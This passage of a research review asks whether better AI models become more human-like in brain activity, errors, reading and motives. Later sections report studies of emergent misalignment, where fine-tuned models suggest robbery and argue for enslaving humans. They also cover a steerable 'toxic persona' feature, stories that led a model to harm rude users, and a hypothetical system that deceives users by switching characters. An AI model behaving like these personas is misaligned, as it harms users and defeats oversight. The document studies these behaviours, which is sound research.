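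The remaining dataset comes from an online game called ClickMe, not from brain recordings. Players marked the parts of a picture that they thought most helped to identify the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The best model captured about half of the variation in people's marks, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate models, some of which relied on background textures or even watermarks.

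Part of the decline in the trend lines for the neural data could come from there being fewer models at the highest accuracies. The lines follow the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, and the best of a small group will usually score lower than the best of a large one. This would not explain why a model from 2023 does no better than one from 2019, but it makes it harder to tell whether the scores have levelled off or fallen.

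Linsley and colleagues also looked for features of a model's design that predicted how well it fit the neurons. Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were each associated with a better fit. Among the more accurate ones, none of the differences in fit were explained by the number of parameters, the variety of training data or the type of architecture.

### Whether larger language models only have longer vectors

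Studies have found that larger language models predict the brain's responses to language better, but that the gain soon levels off. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023), larger models predicted responses to stories about 15% better than smaller ones. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), going beyond 7 billion parameters brought no substantial improvement, and neither did using newer versions of the same models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that the gain levelled off at a smaller size. In three model families, models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain responses about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse.

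Even the early gain may not reflect better understanding of language. A larger model usually represents each word with a longer vector, which gives the linear map more numbers to combine. Testing on new sentences exposes a map that has only memorised noise, but it does not remove this advantage. A network with random weights still mixes its input in many ways, and a longer vector contains more mixtures that happen to track the brain's response to features such as word length or frequency.

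In *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this by pairing each trained model with an untrained one of the same size and design. They measured how much of the brain data the trained model explained beyond what the untrained one already did. Their untrained models had up to 66 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 billion in earlier controls. With this control, the benefit of scale shrank or reversed, and training sometimes added less as models grew.

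Suppose, for example, that a small trained model explains 10% of the variation in a brain region and its untrained twin explains 4%, while a large model explains 12% and its twin 8%. The large model has the higher score, but training added 6 points to the small model and only 4 to the large one. (These numbers are invented.)

The control is strict, because it counts everything the two models share toward the untrained one. But surprisal, a separate measure, avoids the problem altogether. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, so it is one number per word however large the model is. Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found that larger models do worse here too. One plausible reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they give high probabilities to words,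 such as rare names, that still surprise human readers. If so, larger models fit human data less well because they are better at predicting words.

The same concern applies to the effect of size in DINOv3. The untrained network scored 0.03, and the largest network scored only 0.011 higher than the smallest, so longer vectors could account for some or all of that difference.

### Local intrinsic dimension

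Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations*, propose a geometric property that could explain why some networks match the brain better than others. A network turns each picture into a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the points near any given picture may vary in far fewer ways. One can estimate how many by counting the neighbours within a given radius of a point, then increasing the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid.

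Yu and colleagues estimate the dimension around a point from the distances to its K nearest neighbours:

dimension = [ (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ log(T_K / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹

Here Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and j runs from 1 to K − 1. With K = 3, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a dimension of about 1, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7. The second estimate is higher because in a space of higher dimension, a larger share of the points lies near the edge of the search region. The researchers use many more neighbours and average over all the pictures.

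Researchers compared vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. To remove the advantage of longer vectors, they reduced every model's activity to its 300 most important components. In higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. Models with a lower local dimension matched the brain better, matched other models better and recognised objects more accurately. Larger models and models trained on more pictures also had a lower local dimension.

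A low local dimension might mean that a network has learned to discard irrelevant variation. Two photographs of the same dog differ in lighting, angle and background, and a good network may keep only a few of those differences. This would help with recognition and could make the network more like the brain. But size, training data, accuracy and local dimension all changed together in these models, so the correlations cannot show that dimension is the cause. Yu and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear.

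Other results seem to show the opposite. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) cites evidence that vision models predict the brain better when their representations have more dimensions, and López-Cardona and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the layers of language models. The vision results may be compatible with the earlier ones if one measure covers the whole representation and the other covers small neighbourhoods within it. A thread wound through a room extends in three dimensions, but an ant on it can only walk forwards or backwards. Likewise, a network could spread different kinds of object across many dimensions while each small neighbourhood has only a few. The language result may not conflict either, because it compares layers within a model rather than different models.

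### How far the results conflict

The main studies differ in what they compared as well as in what they found:

| Study | Networks | Compared with | Trend in larger or better networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Language and vision | Human fMRI | Similarity rises, with diminishing returns |
| Raugel and colleagues | One vision family | Human fMRI and MEG | It rises slightly with size |
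| Yu and colleagues | Vision | Human fMRI | It rises |
| Gokce and colleagues | Vision | Monkey neurons and human recordings | It rises, then levels off |
| Linsley and colleagues | Vision | Monkey neurons and human image markings | It rises, then falls |
| Lin and colleagues | Language | Human fMRI and reading times | The gain shrinks or reverses after the size control |

The range of ability among the networks cannot fully explain the conflict, because the studies that found a rise did not use only weak networks. Shen and colleagues took their vision models from the same library as Linsley and colleagues, and the main family of networks that Yu and colleagues studied scores well above 70% on ImageNet.

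The type of recording may matter more. An fMRI voxel blends the activity of many neurons, while the electrodes used in monkeys pick up one neuron or a small group. If networks and brains share broad categories but differ in the details, as image and text networks seem to, better models could match fMRI more closely but individual neurons less closely. This is a guess, and the study by Gokce and colleagues gives it little support. They tested more than 600 vision models with the same procedure on eight datasets, including both monkey neurons and human fMRI, and similarity levelled off on all of them.

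But their study does not rule out a decline. The curve they fitted to each dataset can level off but cannot fall, so a slight decline among the best models would look like a plateau. They also averaged over models, while Linsley and colleagues tracked the models that matched the brain best. A positive correlation across a whole collection, such as the 0.53 for vision models, is also compatible with a decline among the best models, because the weaker models can account for most of the correlation.

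The ClickMe result conflicts least with the others because it measures something different. A linear map tests what information a network contains, while ClickMe tests which parts of a picture the network uses to decide. A network can encode the shape of a fish much as a brain does and still identify the fish from the angler's hands around it. So a network's representations can stay similar to ours while the way it reaches an answer becomes less similar.

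The studies largely agree that networks become more like the brain as they go from untrained to competent. Beyond that, the gains are small and depend on the measure, and on some measures the resemblance declines. The studies therefore support the convergence claim for representations only up to a level of competence that most current systems have probably passed. They also don't cover the most capable systems, because the comparisons require a model's internal activity, which outside researchers can examine only if the model's parameters are public.

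Researchers can make networks more brain-like by training them for it. Linsley and colleagues rewarded models for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, and the models' match with monkey neurons improved. Gokce and colleagues trained networks partly on brain recordings, and the gains usually carried over to recordings from other experiments. In one network, average similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The effect is small, but it runs against the convergence claim because the gain in similarity came with a loss of accuracy.

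## Whether better models behave and err like people

Brain comparisons leave out the most capable models because their developers keep the parameters private. But anyone can ask these models questions, so researchers can still compare their behaviour with people's.

### What errors reveal

A person and a network can get the same score on a test without making any of the same mistakes. Suppose each names 95% of 200 pictures correctly. The person might get ten blurry pictures wrong, and the network ten sharp pictures of animals in unusual places.

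Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to detect this. It starts from the share of pictures on which both systems are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Two accurate systems agree often by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), corrects for this:

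κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 when the two systems share no more errors than chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

For the person and the network, c_exp is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 20 pictures and agree on 180, so c_obs is 0.90 and κ is about −0.05. If they share six of their ten mistakes, they disagree on eight pictures, so c_obs is 0.96 and κ is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58.

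As with brain similarity, a high score does not prove that two systems work the same way. The measure also counts two wrong answers about the same picture as agreement, even if one is "cat" and the other is "boat". A score near zero is more informative, since systems that use the same method should have trouble with the same pictures.

### Errors in recognising objects

People rarely misname ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues mostly used harder pictures: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The researchers compared the participants' errors with those of 16 networks.

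On the pictures with mismatched textures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which led the Brain-Score benchmark of brain similarity at the time, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like another network's than like a person's. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or mismatched textures. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks made less human-like errors, although only two people took part in that comparison.

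Six years later, Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on half of the same silhouettes and compared them with the same ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of these matched the average κ between two people (0.49), and the other 30 typically reached about 78% of it. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, but others equalled their accuracy without making such human-like errors.

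Some of the shortfall may come from how κ is calculated. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes no mistakes has none in common with people. The people in this experiment named only 72% of the silhouettes correctly. A model that named 90% correctly could not have a κ above 0.44, even if all its mistakes were on pictures that all ten people got wrong. Athreya and Malladi's claim that accuracy leaves κ free to vary holds only for models well below this level of accuracy.

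A falling κ can therefore mean that a model has stopped making human mistakes or that it makes strange ones of its own. Both depart from human behaviour, but the strange mistakes are harder to anticipate.

The measurements are also imprecise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a well-known set of results on distorted photographs and found that the uncertainty was too large to separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. It was still clear that people agree with each other more than models agree with people. In *LAION-C* (2025), which uses distortions designed for newer vision models, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

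A model can also be human-like on one visual task and not on another. Athreya and Malladi asked models to pick the odd one out among three colours or three objects, and the models that agreed most with people about colours often showed only ordinary agreement about objects. In another task, models counted the groups of coloured dots in a chart. People can keep track of only about 6 to 12 colours at once, and no family of models showed this limit.

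*Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested visual memory. People and models saw a series of pictures and judged whether two of them matched in category, identity or position. The researchers measured how closely each system's pattern of right and wrong answers followed the human one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than people, but it and the other large vision-language models followed the human pattern less closely than most of the small networks the researchers had trained on these tasks. Even the best systems were only 64% as consistent with people as groups of people were with each other. Enlarging one type of small network beyond a certain size made it more accurate but no more human-like.

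### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but a network labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

The attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's score for the wrong label, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Changing each value by ε in the best direction raises the score by ε Σ |wᵢ|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 15. Each change is too small to notice, but all of them raise the score. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough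 like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

Changes to pictures designed to fool neural networks can also influence people's judgements. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for a fraction of a second, and the changes pushed them towards the wrong answer. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for instance, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

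So people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but changes that slightly bias a person's guess can reverse a network's answer. Neither experiment tested whether this difference shrinks as networks become more capable.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Adversarial images require an attacker, but capable models also fail on ordinary questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 such questions. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

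The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly. When models had to get all four versions right in repeated attempts, those five averaged 85.8%, and weaker models scored as low as 18.6%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% were misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% were miscounts. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so visual errors are moderately overrepresented. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text.

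These scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers used only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. People would also look erratic on a test made from questions that somebody had once got wrong, and they would slip occasionally if they had to answer hundreds of questions several times. The types of error are better evidence of a difference between models and people, since few adults would miscount a handful of mugs they could look at for as long as they liked.

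On this test, the better models behave more like people in the simple sense that they usually get the answer right. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models on tasks that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and programming, so progress in those areas had evidently not given the models the same visual skills as people.

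### Abstraction in networks, monkeys and children

Networks that fail to behave like adults might resemble a less developed mind rather than an alien one. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* explores this possibility by comparing more than 200 networks with macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. All of them had to choose the picture that matched a sample. Three increasingly abstract tasks required matching by what the pictures showed, by how regular a shape was, and by relations between things.

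As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both differed more from those of human adults. The networks' representations still shared some structure with those of every human group. How closely a network matched people depended partly on its size and on whether its training included language. If weaker networks are at an earlier stage of development, improving them might make them more human-like, much as children come to think like adults.

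But monkeys and networks could both fail a task for different reasons. Comparing their individual errors would be a stricter test. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) made this kind of comparison between networks, children and adults. On distorted pictures, children made errors much like those of adults, while networks made different ones. A merely immature network should have erred like the children, so this result counts against the developmental reading. However, the study's networks are several generations old, and it tested object recognition rather than reasoning about relations.

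### Predicting what people choose

Psychologists can also describe their experiments in words and give them to language models. Centaur is the best-known product of this approach. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts of experiments containing ten million human choices. In the main test, the model reads a transcript up to a participant's next choice and assigns a probability to each option. The more probability it gives to the option the person chose, the better its score.

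Critics mainly dispute what a high score means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur's makers present it as a candidate unified theory of the mind and take its success as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. But a good forecast requires only what Pylyshyn called weak equivalence, which means producing the same outputs as people, whether or not the underlying process is the same. If a participant has pressed the left button nine times in a row, a model can predict the tenth press by copying the pattern, without any of the preferences that produced it.

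Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole experiment, because the transcript shows the model the person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Some of Centaur's makers and many other researchers have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201 to test Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than a model without the extra training, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain its advantage.

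The same study bears more directly on the convergence claim, because it compared successive generations of models. In the Qwen family, each generation of base models, which have only been pretrained, predicted human choices better than the last. Post-training made models worse at predicting them in almost every comparison, whether it trained them to follow instructions, reason or process images.

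The loss of human-likeness from instruction training has also grown, from a Cohen's d of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, and by convention even 0.2 is a small effect. The wider gap doesn't show that finished assistants are becoming less human-like, since they may be becoming more human-like but more slowly than the base models.

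Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human habits with correct answers. People rely on shortcuts when they reason, and a base model learns to predict the resulting mistakes. Training that rewards correct answers would then remove those mistakes from the model's responses. This fits the finding that the loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Post-trained models also give less varied answers than people do, but further analysis showed that this does not fully explain the loss. An assistant can therefore sound warm and human but predict what people would do less accurately than the base model it was trained from.

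Giving a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and education hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. A model may therefore capture what people tend to do without being able to imitate a particular person.

### Reading times

Among more powerful language models, the better ones are less like human readers. People slow down at words they did not expect, so researchers compare the time a reader spends on each word with the word's surprisal, which is high when a model assigns the word a low probability. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found that those better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times.

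*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 13 models from two families and found that the larger ones predicted human reading times less well and were particularly likely to underestimate how long people would spend on names. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) then varied model size and the amount of training separately. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of text, far fewer than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3, and less well with further training.

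*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares a wide range of models and finds that as they get better at predicting words, their fit to human reading times first improves and then worsens. The pattern appears both when people press a key to reveal each word and when a camera tracks their eyes.

Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between large models and human readers to the models remembering too much. Many readers don't know where Elvis Presley was born, so they slow down at "Tupelo", while a large model assigns it a high probability. Llama 3's training text was at least 150,000 times as long as everything an English-speaking child typically encounters by age 12.

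Models also remember earlier text much better than people do. When a passage repeats, they predict its words almost perfectly the second time, but people do not. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" to be a noun, and they often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" as correct. Models have much less trouble with either. The memory explanation has some experimental support, because several studies found that surprisal fits human reading better when researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words.

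The effect persists in more recent work. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out one explanation, that the models had an unfair advantage because the test passages were in their training data. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the best predictions come from models that behave like n-gram models, an older technology that estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. Adding word frequencies to the predictions also helps more as language models improve, which suggests that the models' probabilities increasingly miss something that affects readers.

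However, large models may still resemble people at an earlier stage of processing. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that predictions taken from the middle layers of large models fit human reading at least as well as those of small models. A large model might form expectations similar to a reader's before reaching its own, more accurate ones. If so, part of its internal process has remained human-like even though its behaviour has become less so.

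### Human abilities and human limits

Three cognitive scientists at Roundtable, which sells a service for telling people from machines, argue in *AI Capability isn't Humanness* that scaling will widen the gap between AI and people. They reason that human thought developed under limits, including slow neurons, little working memory and the need to act quickly. AI systems do not share these limits, and larger systems are even less constrained.

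The reading results fit this argument well. A more capable model is less likely to reproduce human behaviour that comes from forgetting or confusion. The same applies to the limit on counting colours and the reasoning shortcuts that post-training removes. Developers can restore some of these habits by training models on human choices, as with Centaur, but models can improve without them.

But the argument does not hold for everything models do. Base models have become better at predicting people's choices, including their mistakes, because they are trained to predict what people write. Some of the most accurate commercial models also have trouble with the same silhouettes as people do. And better models agree with people more often on easy questions because people get those questions right.

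The convergence claim therefore holds for behaviour mainly where people are competent, or where training rewards a model for predicting people. It fails where human behaviour comes from limits that models no longer have. The mistakes capable models still make are a separate problem. They have become rarer on Humanity's First Exam, but many of them, especially in vision, are still ones a person would hardly ever make.

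## What models take from human text and what reinforcement learning changes

Human-like behaviour and representations don't establish whether an AI could have human motives. A language model might learn such motives from human writing, much of which is about what people want, and later training might then change them. How human an assistant's motives are therefore depends on what it learned in pretraining and how much of that remains after later training.

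### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make the case for human-like motives in AI with what they call the persona selection model. They first argue that to predict a story, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants, much as a novelist does. For example, when the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, it had David give her a lukewarm reference.

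A persona is a character that a model can simulate, such as a real person, an invented one or a robot from a film. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more precisely as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, as long as both kinds of writing reflect the same values.

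A base model can serve as a rough assistant even before post-training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave one the text of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, followed by a new question. The most likely continuation of such a document is another helpful reply. According to Marks and colleagues, a post-trained model still works this way, but training has refined the character into a detailed persona, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, concludes that users are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

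The model also predicts how training on one task will affect behaviour on others. For each training example, one asks what sort of character would give that reply, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

Suppose a network starts with a probability of 99% that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious. A careful assistant leaves a security flaw in its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. (These numbers are invented, and real training takes far more examples.) But if the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would not change. Marks and colleagues think this strict form of the view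 goes somewhat too far, because post-training also teaches some new things.

The characters don't have to be human. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Claude's training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard goal in stories about AI takeovers. The persona selection model therefore predicts motives that are familiar from human writing, including writing about dangerous machines.

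### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that the training data did not have to be code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 questions, most of them on other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Copies trained on good advice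 about the same subjects did not change in this way.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four smaller open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of open-ended questions. After training on sound advice, they did so for at most 0.5%. Most answers from the harmful versions were still acceptable, so the training had not turned the Assistant into a consistently misaligned character.

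A model's shift from careless code to robbing banks is easier to explain if the model learned something about who was writing, rather than only a habit of writing bad code. A person who deliberately harms users in one way is more likely to harm people in others. Marks and colleagues cite a stranger case, in which training on archaic names for birds led a model to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

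The persona selection model also explains why the wording of the request matters. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer made the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the alignment that earlier training had added. Wang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The model without safety training had still learned to be helpful, and the narrow training could have eroded that. But losing helpfulness should mostly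 make a model less reliable, and it is less clear why it would lead the model to recommend crime.

### The "toxic persona" feature

If harmful training works by shifting the model towards another character, there should be some trace of that character inside the network. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few components from a very large set. The set contained 2.1 million components, which researchers call features. Each one corresponds to a direction d in the space of the model's possible activity. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then test what it does by adding it to the model's activity h while the model writes:

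h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers applied this test to the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful training, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

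Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect quickly. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if the harmful training moved the model towards a character it could already portray than if it built new values from scratch.

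Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after harmful training of the same model. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. To find out what sort of writing the features come from, the researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

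This fits the idea that models learn villainous behavior from human writing, but the next experiment complicates it. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the documents themselves, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable requests. The models became incoherent more often than they became malicious. The researchers then had another AI model write new questions and answers on the same themes. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10% of the time and few incoherent ones. Training on questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents had a weaker effect.

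One interpretation is that a villain's biography gives a model no reason to think the Assistant is a villain, but an answer in the Assistant's voice does. The researchers couldn't tell, though, whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from some property of AI-written text. The search also doesn't show that these particular documents taught the models anything, because the developers haven't published their training data.

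### The Assistant before post-training

The persona selection model implies that the raw material for the Assistant exists before post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and recorded its average internal activity in each role over as many as 1,200 responses. They did the same while the model behaved as its ordinary self. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

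Assistant axis = (average activity as the Assistant) − (average activity across the other roles)

In all three models, this direction roughly matched the main way the roles differed. Evaluators, tutors and consultants lay near the Assistant's end, while bards, ghosts and hermits lay far from it. Pushing a model's activity away from that end made the model more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When the researchers did this to Qwen 3 32B, gave it the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo.

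To see what the axis meant before post-training, the researchers took it from two post-trained models and applied it to base models from the same families. A base model has no Assistant to describe, so they had it complete sentences such as "My job is to". As they pushed the model's activity towards the Assistant end of the axis, more completions were in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. So the axis already separated helpful people from other characters before post-training, which seems to have added the association with being an AI.

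Emotion follows a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can read the emotional content of a text from a base model's activity as well as from a post-trained model's. Post-training rearranges this information, which the base model already has.

Post-training does more than select from what a model learned in pretraining. Some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, which base models cannot do. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) explains this as recognition of the Assistant's writing and finds that the Assistant has a special place in the network's representations. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models, although in one study these features made up less than 1% of the total. They add that reused features may be easier for people to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would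 overestimate how much a model reuses.

Post-training also ties the model only loosely to its character. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations on four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were also more likely to answer harmful requests. So even if the Assistant has good values, the system may not always be acting as the Assistant.

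### Stories about other people

If a model treats the Assistant as one character among many, stories about other characters might change the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with short stories whose characters are all human. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. The advice is good in all but 100 of them, where the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model then did the same in ordinary conversations, giving harmful advice in 16% of those where the user was rude and in none where the user stayed polite.

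Preferences also carried over from the stories to the model. In some stories, advisers' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, although they never said so and their advice was good. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time. After training on stories in which the advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, it did so 66% of the time.

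The Assistant copied more quirks from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. After training on both, the Assistant brought up the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of tests and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case bees were easier to learn. In another test, the Assistant copied quirks 50% of the time from characters who owned mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities, compared with 22% from otherwise identical characters with items from other universities. Developers don't train assistants to think of themselves as graduates of elite universities, so post-training evidently leaves them with some human associations that their developers did not choose.

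These results support the idea that the Assistant shares internal machinery with human characters, but they do not fit the Bayesian version of the persona selection model very well. A story about a man who mentions bees when contradicted is not evidence that the Assistant would do the same, and no recognisable type of person has that habit. *Story Imprinting* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which a model that learns to do something in one internal state also tends to do it in similar states. If so, the Assistant may acquire conditional habits that no coherent human character would have.

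### What might lie beneath the character

The Assistant may be a human-like character, but an underlying network produces it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about that network and are unsure which is right.

| View | What produces the Assistant | Would understanding the Assistant be enough to predict the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no aims | Yes, apart from errors in the simulation |
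| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character appears | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if that character plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | A simulator of a whole story in which the Assistant appears | No, because the plot may corrupt the Assistant |
| Masked shoggoth | An agent with alien aims, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | No |

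(A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft.)

The router, the least familiar of these, shows how a system could serve an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though neither character is dishonest, so examining Alice and Bob would not reveal the deception.

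Some evidence counts against the extreme views. If an agent with its own aims were in charge, we might expect signs of it when the Assistant is absent. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, but left out the usual markers of a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file, much as a base model would. This is weak evidence against a hidden agent, because one might appear only in rare situations.

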